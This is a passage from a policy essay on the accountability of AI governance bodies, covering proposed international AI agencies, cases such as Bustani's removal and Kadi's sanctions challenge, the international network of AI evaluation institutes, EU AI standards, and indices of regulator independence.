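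The government could still abuse its power to assign auditors. If it had a grudge against a developer, it could send that developer the harshest auditor every year. Choosing the auditor by lottery would prevent this, once there are enough qualified firms.

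## To whom would an international AI agency answer?

A national regulator can do little about a model that a company builds abroad, so some people want an international agency for AI. In spring 2023 three of OpenAI's co-founders, including Sam Altman, proposed one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It would have governed work on superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans at every mental task. Altman repeated the idea in February 2026 and warned in the same speech that centralising AI "in one company or country could lead to ruin", as quoted in Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). But an agency strong enough to prevent such centralisation would itself concentrate a lot of power.

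Governments are a long way from founding an international AI agency. In September 2026, 22 signatories, including Germany, Spain and the European Commission, proposed that UN members explore an institution that could set standards, allow verification and convene governments when AI passes certain capability thresholds (Diario de Pernambuco, *Grupo de países quer criar um órgão de supervisão global da IA*, 2026). The United States, China, Britain, France and Italy did not sign. At the UN Security Council that month, the American representative rejected global governance of AI, while China's representative called for limits and close cooperation, according to the Russian news site CNews.

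States can move faster after a shock. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* gives the example of the International Energy Agency, which governments created after the oil shocks of the 1970s. If governments rushed to found an agency after an AI disaster, they would probably start from an existing model or draft, so it matters who would control the agencies people have already designed.

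### How states control the IAEA

The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A Board of Governors from 35 member states runs it. Thirteen of these states get their seats because of their nuclear capability, and the General Conference of all members elects the other 22 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*). The Board meets five times a year, appoints the agency's head and judges whether states have complied (Chesterman, 2021, *Weapons of Mass Disruption*). The General Conference meets once a year and must approve the budget and the Board's choice of head.

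If inspectors find a violation, the IAEA's Board can report the country to the UN Security Council. In February 2006 the Board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. The IAEA cannot impose sanctions itself, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto them. The agency is also small, with a budget of about $700 million and 2,500 staff in 2021. Chesterman puts it at less than a quarter of the size of Tokyo's fire department.

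The head of the IAEA therefore has a forum in Bovens's sense, since the Board can demand explanations and refuse a second term. But the agency is much stricter with some states than with others. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five nuclear-armed states and tried to stop others from joining them (Global Governance Forum, *Lessons from Existing WMD Multilateral Programmes and Platforms*, 2024). IAEA inspections exist mainly to check that the treaty's other members do not acquire nuclear weapons. The five accept inspection only at civilian sites that they volunteer, so they give up little by supporting a strict inspector.

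### Companies without a seat

Private companies, not states, build most frontier models. In Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, Chesterman suggests this may be the greatest obstacle to copying the IAEA, because international organisations are badly suited to admitting companies and often refuse to. An agency that excluded the developers would lack much of the knowledge it needs, but including them would mean it was partly run by the companies it inspects. Chesterman sees two solutions, either to let companies take part or to break them up.

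A developer without a vote could still influence the agency through its government. If inspectors wanted to examine an American data centre, the company that owned it could ask the US government to object, and other members would see only the government's objection. A developer that had fallen out with its own government, as Anthropic did in 2026, would have no government to object on its behalf.

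AI is also harder to inspect than nuclear technology. Nuclear energy depends on specific materials. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and Chesterman expects AI weapons to be neither. An AI agency would probably have to inspect code, chips and staff as well as buildings, so it would learn many more secrets than the IAEA does.

### Proposals from mild to drastic

Chesterman's own proposal, an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, is fairly mild. Members would share the benefits of AI widely and agree to a few "red lines", chiefly against autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and systems that nobody could contain. The agency would develop standards, share information about rogue systems and receive warnings of emergencies. States would handle enforcement, and the Security Council could step in if an emergency threatened international peace. Chesterman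 points to the IAEA's Board as a lesson in structure but does not specify voting rules.

Chesterman and Hall (2026), who were both involved in the UN's advisory body on AI, describe an even milder version of the agency in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*. It would not license every model and could begin as a coalition without the United States or China. Such an agency would threaten hardly anyone, but it would also have no power over most of the leading developers until those two countries joined.

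The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that fears superintelligence would cause human extinction, wants something much stronger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a treaty drafted for the institute. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, less than developers used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Smaller runs above 10²² would need approval. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The treaty would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer.

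An Executive Council would govern all this, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. They would have to agree on every active decision, including whom to appoint or recall as Director-General, and either could veto decisions by the technical staff. Both would also have to approve inspections of suspicious sites, so each could block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting both countries gather their own intelligence, and the technical staff would have to share everything they learned with both. A developer in India or France would therefore be giving its secrets to the two countries where its strongest competitors are based.

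A rival draft gives smaller countries far more say. *Article III*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency in which every member state has a vote in an annual conference. The conference would elect ten members of a 15-seat council, and the permanent members of the Security Council would hold the other five seats but have no veto. With the full council voting, eight votes could approve an inspection, so a superpower could not block an inspection of its own data centres on its own. It could still refuse to join, which is presumably why Scher and colleagues give the two leading powers so much control.

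| | International AI agency (Chesterman) | International Superintelligence Agency | US–China coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Left open; the IAEA's Board is the model | All members in the conference; 15 states on the council | The United States and China, by consensus |
| Who inspects | Mainly states; the agency shares information | The agency, after a majority vote of the council | Inspectors acceptable to both sides, after US–China approval; each power's own intelligence services |
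| Who can order a halt | States; the Security Council in an emergency | The head for 30 days, by tightening limits; then a council majority | The head for 30 days, by tightening limits; then both powers |
| Who can remove the head | Left open | Two-thirds of the council | Both powers together |

The most drastic idea is for a single international project to build advanced AI while everyone else stops. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy and colleagues (2023) propose a consortium that would be the world's only advanced AI facility. *Taking control* (2023) says the consortium would prevent others from developing advanced AI illegally and would be under "democratic oversight". That could mean one vote per state, in which case Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would count as much as India. It could also mean votes weighted by population, which would give India and China over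 a third of the total and the United States, where most of today's leading developers are based, about 4%. The United States seems unlikely to hand over its best models under either system.

The consortium would also need someone to check its own work. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a centralised project of this kind have a civilian-led board of technical experts whose recommendations would be binding. The proposal is modelled partly on the American board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons facilities, although the Secretary of Energy can reject that board's advice. Making the recommendations binding would be an improvement, provided that the consortium's managers could not choose the experts.

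### The removal of José Bustani

In 2002 the United States forced out José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat and the first Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical sites around the world. Member states had unanimously reappointed him in 2000 for a second term running until May 2005.

Early in 2002 the US government accused Bustani of mismanagement and of acting without consulting members, and pressed him to resign. He thought the real reason was that he had been trying to persuade Iraq to join the chemical weapons treaty, which would have brought in his inspectors while Washington was making its case for war. American officials denied that this was the reason. Bustani refused to resign, and a motion of no confidence failed in the organisation's executive council in March. The United States, which paid 22% of the budget, then called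 a special conference of all members. On 22 April the conference dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

Bustani complained to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. In July 2003 the tribunal set aside the dismissal. It held that the members had unlawfully cut short his fixed term, on vague grounds and without a fair procedure, and that an international official's independence protects the organisation as well as the official. He received his pay for the rest of the term and €50,000 in moral damages. But by then a successor had been in the job for a year, and the invasion of Iraq had begun four months earlier.

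The case is good evidence that a powerful state can capture an inspection agency, whether or not Bustani was right about the motive. Any later head would know that Washington could end their appointment early and that a tribunal would award compensation only long afterwards. But powerful states do not always succeed. In 2005 the Bush administration opposed a third term for Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's head, who had publicly doubted the administration's claims about Iraq's nuclear programme. It found too little support on the IAEA's Board, which reappointed him.

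### Cholera in Haiti

Bustani could take his case to a tribunal, but people outside an international organisation often can't. Haitians discovered this after October 2010, when cholera broke out downstream from a camp of UN peacekeepers from Nepal. Sewage from the camp had very probably contaminated a river. The outbreak, Haiti's first on record in at least a century, made about 800,000 people ill and killed nearly 10,000.

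Under a 1946 treaty, national courts cannot hear claims against the UN unless it waives its immunity. In return, the UN must provide another way to settle private disputes. Its agreement with Haiti called for a claims commission, but nobody ever set one up. When lawyers submitted claims for about 5,000 cholera victims in 2011, the UN replied over a year later that it would not consider them because they involved political and policy matters.

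Victims then sued in New York. In August 2016 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case, ruling that the UN keeps its immunity even if it fails to provide another way to settle claims. That December the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, apologised for the UN's role and announced a $400 million plan to fight cholera and help those affected. Governments gave only a small fraction of the money.

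International organisations need some immunity, or any member state could use its own courts to harass them. But an AI agency with the UN's immunity could do a lot of damage to outsiders. Suppose its inspectors mistook a data centre for a secret training site, and the government cut off the power. A hospital that kept its records there could perhaps sue the government, but not the agency. The treaty could fix this by creating a claims tribunal with its own funding before the agency starts work, and by making the agency's immunity depend on the tribunal.

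### No country outside

An agency that could stop AI development everywhere would be more dangerous than either of these organisations. If Britain bans a harmless model by mistake, a Japanese company can still build it, and British voters will eventually see what they are missing. A British researcher whom the regulator treats unfairly can move to Canada. Under a worldwide ban, nobody could lawfully build the model to show that it was harmless, and the researcher could not escape the agency by moving abroad.

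Control of such an agency would also be very valuable, because the agency would decide who may build the technology. Control of a consortium with a monopoly would be even more valuable, because the consortium would own the only frontier models as well as police everyone else. If a few governments took it over and used its models to spy on their opponents, no other country would have an equally good model to defend itself with.

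In 1795 Immanuel Kant preferred a world of separate states to a universal monarchy, which he expected to become a "soulless despotism". The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a totalitarian world government could last a very long time, partly because no free country would remain to show people an alternative. Both were writing about a government with power over everything. An AI agency would leave elections, courts and police to its members, so comparing Chesterman's proposal to a world government is unfair. The comparison fits the consortium better, especially if AI comes to run much of the economy and the armed forces.

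Supporters of strong agencies reply that the alternative is worse. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse parts of their plan, such as monitoring researchers. But they expect a private company to build superintelligence if there is no treaty, perhaps leaving one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. Others point out that one government already makes decisions for the whole world. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, notes that when Washington let Anthropic restore its most capable model in June, the first institutions to get it back were all American, although the consequences were global.

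Accascina's point is a good reason to give other countries a voice, but a modest agency could do that. The reply from Scher and colleagues is stronger the sooner superintelligence is likely to arrive and the more power it would bring. Someone who expects it within a few years, and thinks its owners could dominate everyone else, may reasonably prefer a treaty despite serious risks of abuse. If they thought it was many decades away, they would be accepting those risks now for a distant benefit.

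In the US–China plan, the danger would come more from the two governments behind the agency than from the agency itself. Its technical staff would have no army, but any member could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres, if there were credible evidence that someone was developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty. Other members would agree not to retaliate as long as the action was necessary and proportionate. The Council would judge that afterwards, and since its decisions need consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. The two could also amend the treaty for everyone, and India could recommend changes but not block them.

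### Would safeguards work?

One common answer is to give the agency a narrow mandate. Nabil warns in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that an agency without a specific mandate would have to reconcile too many competing priorities. A narrow mandate works well for Chesterman's red lines but is hard to maintain in a treaty that limits computing power. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms cut the calculations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. After four years, developers would need only 1/81 as many, so 16 chips could do what about 1,300 did before. The agency would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. The draft treaty therefore restricts research as well, which means officials have to decide which ideas are dangerous, and the draft lets them change which research is restricted.

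The agency could also inspect without giving orders, as the IAEA does. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose a similar international body that would certify countries rather than companies, with states refusing certain imports from countries that fail. A bad agency can do much less direct harm if it cannot give orders. But if referral to the Security Council were the only sanction, it would achieve nothing against American or Chinese developers, because both countries have a veto. An inspector's findings can also have violent consequences. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board declared that Iran had broken its obligations, and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day. Israel had planned the attack well before the vote, but the finding made it easier to justify.

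Requiring a supermajority makes it harder for one bloc to control an agency, but how much harder depends on whether absent and abstaining members count. The treaty that Bustani's organisation enforces requires two-thirds of the members present and voting for decisions like his removal, and abstentions do not count. The 48 states that removed him were 87% of those voting but only about a third of all members. If the rule had required two-thirds of the whole membership, the motion would have needed about 97 votes and failed. *Article III* requires two-thirds of the council to dismiss the head but does not specify whether absent members count. If they don't, seven members might be able to dismiss the head when only ten are present, which is enough for a valid meeting.

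High voting thresholds also protect whatever is already in force. The US–China treaty imposes a ban from the start, and both governments must support an amendment to lift it. If China came to believe that superintelligence was safe, the United States could still keep the ban in place indefinitely, perhaps because the ban suited American companies. A better rule would require a supermajority both to impose a halt and to renew it, so that the halt ends unless most members still want it.

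A right of withdrawal would let countries escape an abusive agency, but it would also let them leave in order to break the rules. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Scher and colleagues would therefore let countries withdraw after 12 months' notice, but only if they hand over or disable their large chip clusters and their equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, they could still face military strikes if they tried to build superintelligence. Under these conditions, countries would hardly have a right to leave. A more generous rule would let a departing country keep its chips and let the others respond only by refusing to sell it more. But if the United States or China left on those terms, it could resume building frontier models almost at once, and the rest would probably follow. A worldwide ban would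 therefore not survive a real right to leave, though a weak agency could safely grant one.

Expiry dates have a similar drawback. Companies could stockpile chips and plan their largest training run for the day after the ban ended. The agency could reduce this danger by letting the ban expire while inspections continued for another year or two, so that other countries would at least see a large training run coming and have time to negotiate. An expiry date also does not guarantee that the ban will end. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

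## What rules bind international networks of AI regulators?

Governments can coordinate their oversight of AI without a treaty. Their officials can meet a few times a year, agree on a method for testing models and apply it at home. Few rules bind the officials in this work, and they adopt most of those rules themselves.

### How a recommendation becomes law

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and bank supervisors meet, has operated without a treaty since 1974, and its decisions have no legal force. In 1988 it recommended that international banks hold capital, much of it shareholders' money, worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. Business loans counted in full and most home mortgages at half their value. A bank therefore needed £8 million of capital to lend £100 million to manufacturers, but only £4 million to lend the same sum to home buyers. More than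 100 countries eventually wrote the recommendation into their own rules.

A manufacturer that could no longer get a loan had hardly anyone to complain to. If its parliament voted on the rules, officials had already settled the text abroad. A court could check whether the national regulator had followed national law, but not whether the Committee should have counted mortgages at half their value in its capital rules. Each official who had helped negotiate the rules could truthfully say that the others had wanted them too.

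### Global administrative law

Within a country, administrative law sets out whom officials must hear before they decide, what they must publish and who may challenge the result. *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart, 2005) argued that similar principles were emerging for bodies that regulate across borders. Transparency means outsiders can see the decisions and the documents behind them. Participation means the people affected can comment before a decision. Bovens would call this consultation. The body should also give reasons that answer the main objections, and someone independent should be able to review what it did.

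They distinguished five types of global administration, which often overlap. They wrote long before AI regulators existed, so the last column applies their types to newer bodies.

| Type | Example from 2005 | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Formal international organisation | UN Security Council and its committees | None yet |
| Network of national officials | Basel Committee | International network of AI institutes |
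| National regulators carrying out an international scheme | Environmental regulators that limit greenhouse gases | The EU's AI Office, if it applies the network's methods |
| Mixed public and private body | Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets food standards | European standards bodies working at the Commission's request |
| Private body | International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | ISO's committee on AI |

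Most of the rules for international networks of regulators are law only in a loose sense. Kingsbury and colleagues acknowledge that treaties rarely deal with administrative procedure, and that those that do usually bind states rather than networks of officials. So a network that meets in private and does not explain its decisions will normally break no law.

A country can regulate how its own officials take part in an international network, as the US Congress did when it required American regulators to report to it before they agreed to recommendations from groups like the Basel Committee. A network can also adopt its own procedures. By 2005, the Basel Committee was posting drafts of its next agreement online, inviting comments and giving reasons for its revisions. Review is the hardest demand to meet because, as Kingsbury and colleagues point out, it is often unclear what a court should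 review when nobody has made a binding decision.

### The Kadi case

An outside court can sometimes force an international body to change its procedure. In 1999 the UN Security Council ordered states to freeze the assets of people connected with the Taliban, and it later extended the order to al-Qaeda. In October 2001 the Council committee that keeps the list added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, at the request of the United States, according to Diritti Comparati's *Kadi II, or the happy ending of K's trial*. The EU copied his name into a regulation that froze his assets in Europe.

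Nobody showed Kadi the evidence against him or told him why he had been listed. He could not sue the Security Council in any court, so he challenged the EU regulation that had put him on the European list. In 2005 the lower EU court ruled that measures carrying out UN sanctions were essentially immune from review. The Court of Justice disagreed in 2008 and annulled the regulation because the EU had violated his right to defend himself. The judges could not remove him from the UN's list, but European governments now risked having to disobey either the Security Council or their own court.

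The Commission then sent Kadi the UN committee's summary of its reasons, read his comments and kept him on the list. He sued again and won again in July 2013, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court dismisses the appeals against the General Court's 'Kadi II' judgment* (2013). Most of the reasons were detailed enough for him to answer, and one well-founded reason would have been enough to keep him on the list, but the authorities had produced no evidence that he was involved in terrorism. The Court held that the burden of proof lies with the authorities, not the person on the list. Authorities can't cite secrecy to keep evidence from the judges. If they withhold it anyway, the judges decide without it.

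The UN had already begun to change its own procedure in small steps. In 2002, after three Swedish citizens of Somali descent sued in the EU's courts, the committee took two of them off the list and let people ask for removal through a government. In 2006 the Council created the Focal Point, an office that receives requests directly, though EJIL: Talk!'s *Sanctions Under Scrutiny* calls it largely ineffective. The Council made a bigger change in December 2009, 15 months after Kadi's first victory, by creating an independent Ombudsperson to investigate requests. Since 2011, the Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone has taken effect unless the whole committee rejects it or a member refers the case to the Council.

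According to the United Nations (2021), 65 of the 88 requests that had completed the full process by 2021 succeeded. This doesn't mean that three-quarters of all listings were wrong, because people with strong cases may be more likely to apply. The law blog Opinio Juris notes that Kadi had already come off the UN list in October 2012, so his final court victory did not change his status there.

The Ombudsperson deals only with the terrorism list. People on the other UN sanctions lists, who are now the majority, have to use the Focal Point, as the Swiss briefing paper *Enhancing Legitimacy UN Security Council Sanctions by Strengthening Fair and Clear Procedures* (2025) explains. Security Council Report's *Sanctions* (2024) reports that some permanent members of the Council opposed extending the Ombudsperson's work to the other lists. In July 2024, nearly 23 years after the committee listed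 Kadi, the Council unanimously strengthened the Focal Point, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Bolsters Mandate of Focal Point for Delisting* (2024). The Focal Point's procedures now closely resemble the Ombudsperson's.

The lawsuits were one of the pressures on the Council, and they were hard to ignore because it relied on European governments to enforce the sanctions. Kadi could also point to an obvious injury and a European regulation that judges could annul. A company that objects to a testing method recommended by ten AI institutes has neither, at least until a regulator uses the method against it.

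### The network of AI institutes

Government bodies from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its mission statement lists what the members "intend" and "plan" to do "in line with our mandates", which commits them to very little. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Officials could drop "safety" from the name at a meeting because no treaty or statute had set the name.

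*Best Practice* (2026), the first guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, appeared in July. It is for third-party evaluators who run automated tests, in which software, often another AI model, marks the answers. Much of its advice is uncontroversial. For example, evaluators should not adjust their prompts using the questions that produce the final score, just as teachers don't let pupils practise on the exam paper. As a starting point, the guide suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for adjustments and 20% to 30% for the final score. It does not cover tests of AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards or the interpretation of results, which are the more contentious parts of testing.

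Outsiders know little about who takes part in the discussions. Representatives of industry and "other technical organizations" joined the members in San Diego in December 2025, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Industry leaders and civil society groups came to the 2026 meeting in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Neither NIST nor AISI lists the guests or explains how the hosts chose them. A developer may therefore have helped shape the method evaluators will use to judge its models without its uninvited rivals knowing.

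The members also have their own interests. NIST writes that the American centre takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values", and that it will continue to advocate for US interests. Every country does this in international meetings, and it is not improper. But Britain, the coordinator, depends on American consent for access to the newest models, so its officials have a reason to avoid quarrels with the American delegation. If members recorded who had proposed what, outsiders could judge whether this affected the guide.

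The network discloses more about its joint tests. In one exercise led by Singapore, members tested two open models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. They published the method and findings in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Publishing was easier than it would have been for an unreleased model.

The network has published less about how it reaches its recommendations. In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight areas of agreement and five open questions. It noted that participants had not agreed on how flexible report templates should be, but did not identify who had taken which side.

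One of the eight areas of agreement is that evaluators should explain their methods, choices and justifications well enough for others to repeat the work. Canada's institute, in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, calls good reporting a prerequisite for "meaningful oversight". The network could reasonably hold itself to the standard it sets for evaluators. The institute would let evaluators withhold dangerous details, such as test data on chemical weapons, but that exception would hardly cover the list of people who attended a meeting in Seoul.

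The guide also offers no procedure for comments or objections. It builds on an American document that NIST had opened to public comment, so an evaluator in Nairobi could in theory have commented on that document. But the guide cites NIST's initial public draft, so it's unclear whether anyone's comments influenced the guide.

### Could the guide become binding?

The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) made the guide available to Australian evaluators in July, though only as guidance.

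The guide could affect binding law more directly in the EU, where the AI Office both belongs to the network and enforces the AI Act. The guide notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers' evaluations to be valid and reproducible. The code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. It does not define every detail of a valid evaluation, and an official who needs a definition may well look for it in the guide, which the AI Office helped to write.

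Suppose a developer has only 100 expert questions on a rare danger and uses 40 to adjust its prompts and 60 for the final score. The AI Office might object that the guide recommends using at least 70 for adjustments. A footnote in the guide calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and the developer may have had a good reason to use fewer, but the developer would still have to argue against what looks like the scientific consensus of ten institutes. No such case has come to light.

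If the AI Office fined the developer, the developer could sue, as Kadi did, and the judges could ask whether the guide justified the decision. An auditor that used a different method and lost a client because of it would have no decision to challenge. Outsiders like this auditor would benefit most from a chance to object before the network settles on a method.

The network could easily open its draft guides to comment. The American law professor Daniel Esty, writing about global regulation in general, set out a "toolbox" for global bodies that includes conflict-of-interest rules, disclosure of lobbying, published drafts open to comment and documented decisions (Esty 2006). The network's guide came five months after its list of agreed principles, so there was room for a month of comments. A comment period will matter more for the next guides, since UK AISI expects them to focus particularly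 on AI agents, where the choice of method could decide whether a model looks dangerous.

### Who writes the standards for the AI Act?

The work of European standards bodies is much closer to binding law than the network's is. In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write technical standards for high-risk AI systems, including those that help employers choose whom to hire. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a "harmonised" standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. A company may ignore the standard, but then it has to show in some other way that it complies.

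Standards can settle political questions that legislators left open. Suppose a hiring system recommends 30% of the men who apply and 24% of the women, so the women's rate is 0.8 times the men's. The system would pass a standard that required a ratio of at least 0.8 but fail one that required 0.9. The choice of threshold affects thousands of applicants, and engineers have no special authority to make it.

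National standards bodies nominate the experts who draft the standards, and employers often pay for the experts' time. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that 55% of the members of the joint AI committee came from companies or consultancies. Trade unions and consumer groups can take part, and the EU funds some of them, but they have no vote. The committee needs the companies' knowledge, but the companies also have to pay for whatever the standards require.

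These bodies still give outsiders more say than the AI network does. They put drafts out for public comment through their national members, which then vote. The Commission checks the finished standard, and a national government or the European Parliament can formally object to it. In October 2025, with the AI standards badly late, CEN and CENELEC allowed a draft that passes its first vote to skip the usual final vote. That saves months but removes a chance to reject the text after the experts have revised it.

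Until recently, people often had to buy a harmonised standard to read it. In 2018 two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' copyright and income. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled for the non-profits. It held that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the public interest in knowing the law overrode the Commission's reasons for refusing.

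The same reasoning should apply to the AI standards once they are harmonised. A rejected job applicant could then read the test that the hiring system had passed. But the ruling doesn't give the applicant access to drafting meetings or a say in the choice between 0.8 and 0.9. Standards bodies also worry about losing sales that help pay for their work. European standards often copy texts from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sued the European Commission in late 2024 over its disclosure of such standards.

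### Whose procedure, and for which public?

Some scholars doubt that better procedure is the right remedy for global bodies. B. S. Chimni, an Indian scholar of international law, argued in 2004 that international institutions were growing into an "imperial global state" that served powerful countries and a transnational capitalist class. If he is right, comment periods and published reasons could make an unjust system look fair and so help it survive. Kingsbury and colleagues call the charge "certainly plausible".

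A dispute about shrimp supports both sides. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles in the way it required. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose appeal body ruled in 1998 that the United States had given exporting countries no formal chance to be heard. So four developing countries had used a procedural principle against a superpower. But the United States then improved its procedure and kept its restrictions, and the WTO accepted them in 2001.

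Defenders reply that more accountable institutions may give excluded people some initial influence. Chimni later accepted that global administrative law could help people resist the powerful as well as serve the powerful. But Kingsbury and colleagues concede that most proposals would mainly increase accountability to rich countries and their companies. The AI network runs a real risk of this, because Google can assign staff to comment on every draft, while a small Kenyan company probably can't. Kenya is the network's only African member, and there are no members from Latin America or South Asia. Inviting more countries from these regions and paying their travel costs might do more for fairness than a comment period.

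Carol Harlow, a British law professor, objected in 2006 that administrative law is mainly a Western construct that protects Western interests and may burden developing economies. She also feared that judges would take over questions that belong to politics, and preferred to let different systems coexist. Her point about burdens is convincing for elaborate procedures, because an institute with ten employees can't write a reasoned answer to 500 comments. It is less convincing for the basic right to hear an accusation and reply, which Kadi, who came from Saudi Arabia, spent years in European courts trying to secure.

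Stewart (2005), in *U.S. Administrative Law*, answers that global rules must draw on many legal traditions, of which the American is only one. He and his co-authors add that some aims, such as keeping officials within their powers or protecting states from one another, don't presuppose a liberal society. This reply is fair but modest, because those aims would not by themselves give individuals or companies any rights.

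The last objection is that a global body has no agreed public to answer to, since no electorate includes everyone who uses AI. Anne-Marie Slaughter, an American scholar of international relations, thinks networks of officials can largely avoid this problem because each official is accountable at home. British MPs, for example, could ask their minister what AISI agreed to in Seoul. But this doesn't help people in Nigeria, who use the same models and have no institute in the network.

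Kingsbury and colleagues accept that nobody has a convincing theory of global democracy. They suggest it might be better, for now, to leave the question open and concentrate on controlling abuses of power and protecting rights. This is probably the right order for the AI network, because it could publish a draft and answer a Nigerian evaluator's objection without first working out who belongs to a global public.

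## Can the independence and accountability of AI overseers be measured?

People who disagree about whether a body such as CAISSI is independent often mean different things by the word. Political scientists have tried to make the idea more precise with indices, which convert the legal rules about a body into a score for its independence. Economists developed these indices for central banks, and political scientists later applied them to regulators of electricity, telecoms, medicines and food.

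### How an index works

Researchers first choose legal features that should protect a body from interference, such as a long term of office for its head. They score each feature, usually from 0 to 1, and decide how much weight it deserves. Then they add up the weighted scores:

*I* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

Here *s* is the score for a feature, *w* is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. A regulator that scores 1 on a feature with a weight of 0.6, and 0.5 on another with a weight of 0.4, gets an index of 0.8. Researchers have to use their judgement to choose the features, score them and set the weights.

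Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, scored 106 cases of regulation for formal independence, across seven sectors and 17 Western European countries. His index has 21 questions in five equally weighted groups, which cover the agency's head, its board, its relations with government and parliament, its finances and organisation, and its powers. On the question about the head's term, an agency scores 1 if the term is more than eight years, 0.6 if it is five years, and 0 if it is not fixed. On the question about dismissal, it scores 1 if the law rules out dismissing the head, 0.67 if the law allows it only for reasons unrelated to policy, 0.33 if the law doesn't mention it, and 0 if whoever appointed the head can dismiss them at will.

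The average score was 0.41 and the highest was 0.83. About a fifth of the cases scored zero because a ministry regulated directly. By that rule, AISI, CAISI and the EU's AI Office might all score zero, since each is part of a larger executive body.

Gilardi also found that utility regulators were on average about twice as independent as regulators of food, medicines and the environment. He argues that governments give up control over utility regulators to reassure investors, who can't withdraw their investment once they have built a power station. An AI safety regulator mainly protects the public, so the need to reassure investors gives a government less reason to make it independent.

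Because each group has the same weight, the only question in the group on powers counts six times as much as the question on the length of the head's term.

### Letting the data set the weights

Hanretty and Koop, in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, object that such weights are arbitrary and that broad powers shouldn't count as independence, because how many powers an agency has doesn't determine how freely it can use them. They put Gilardi's questions to agencies around the world, got answers from 175, and analysed them with a statistical method from educational testing.

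An examiner can't see a pupil's ability directly but can infer it from the answers. A question that strong pupils get right and weak pupils get wrong is informative, and one that both answer equally well is useless. Hanretty and Koop treat each agency as a pupil and each legal feature as an exam question:

*x* = *α* + *βθ* + *ε*

In this equation, *θ* is the agency's underlying independence, and *x* is how strongly it tends to have a given protection. *β* measures how closely that protection is associated with independence, *α* allows for some protections being more common than others, and *ε* is random variation. A protection whose *β* is near zero gets almost no weight in the estimate of *θ*.

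Hanretty and Koop dropped four features that failed this test: who appoints the head, who appoints the board, whether the agency has exclusive powers, and what it must report to the legislature. The results also cast doubt on how Gilardi treated silence in the law, because agencies whose laws said nothing about dismissal could be more independent overall than agencies with explicit but weak protection against it.

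One weakness of the method is that it identifies which legal protections usually occur together, not which ones work. For example, it gives very little weight to the source of an agency's budget, perhaps because governments choose funding rules for unrelated reasons. But it would be strange to ignore money when judging CAISSI, whose small budget comes from the government that might want to influence it. Hanretty and Koop accept that theory could justify keeping a feature that the data don't support, but they doubt that anyone knows enough about independence to make that choice.

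### The OECD's survey

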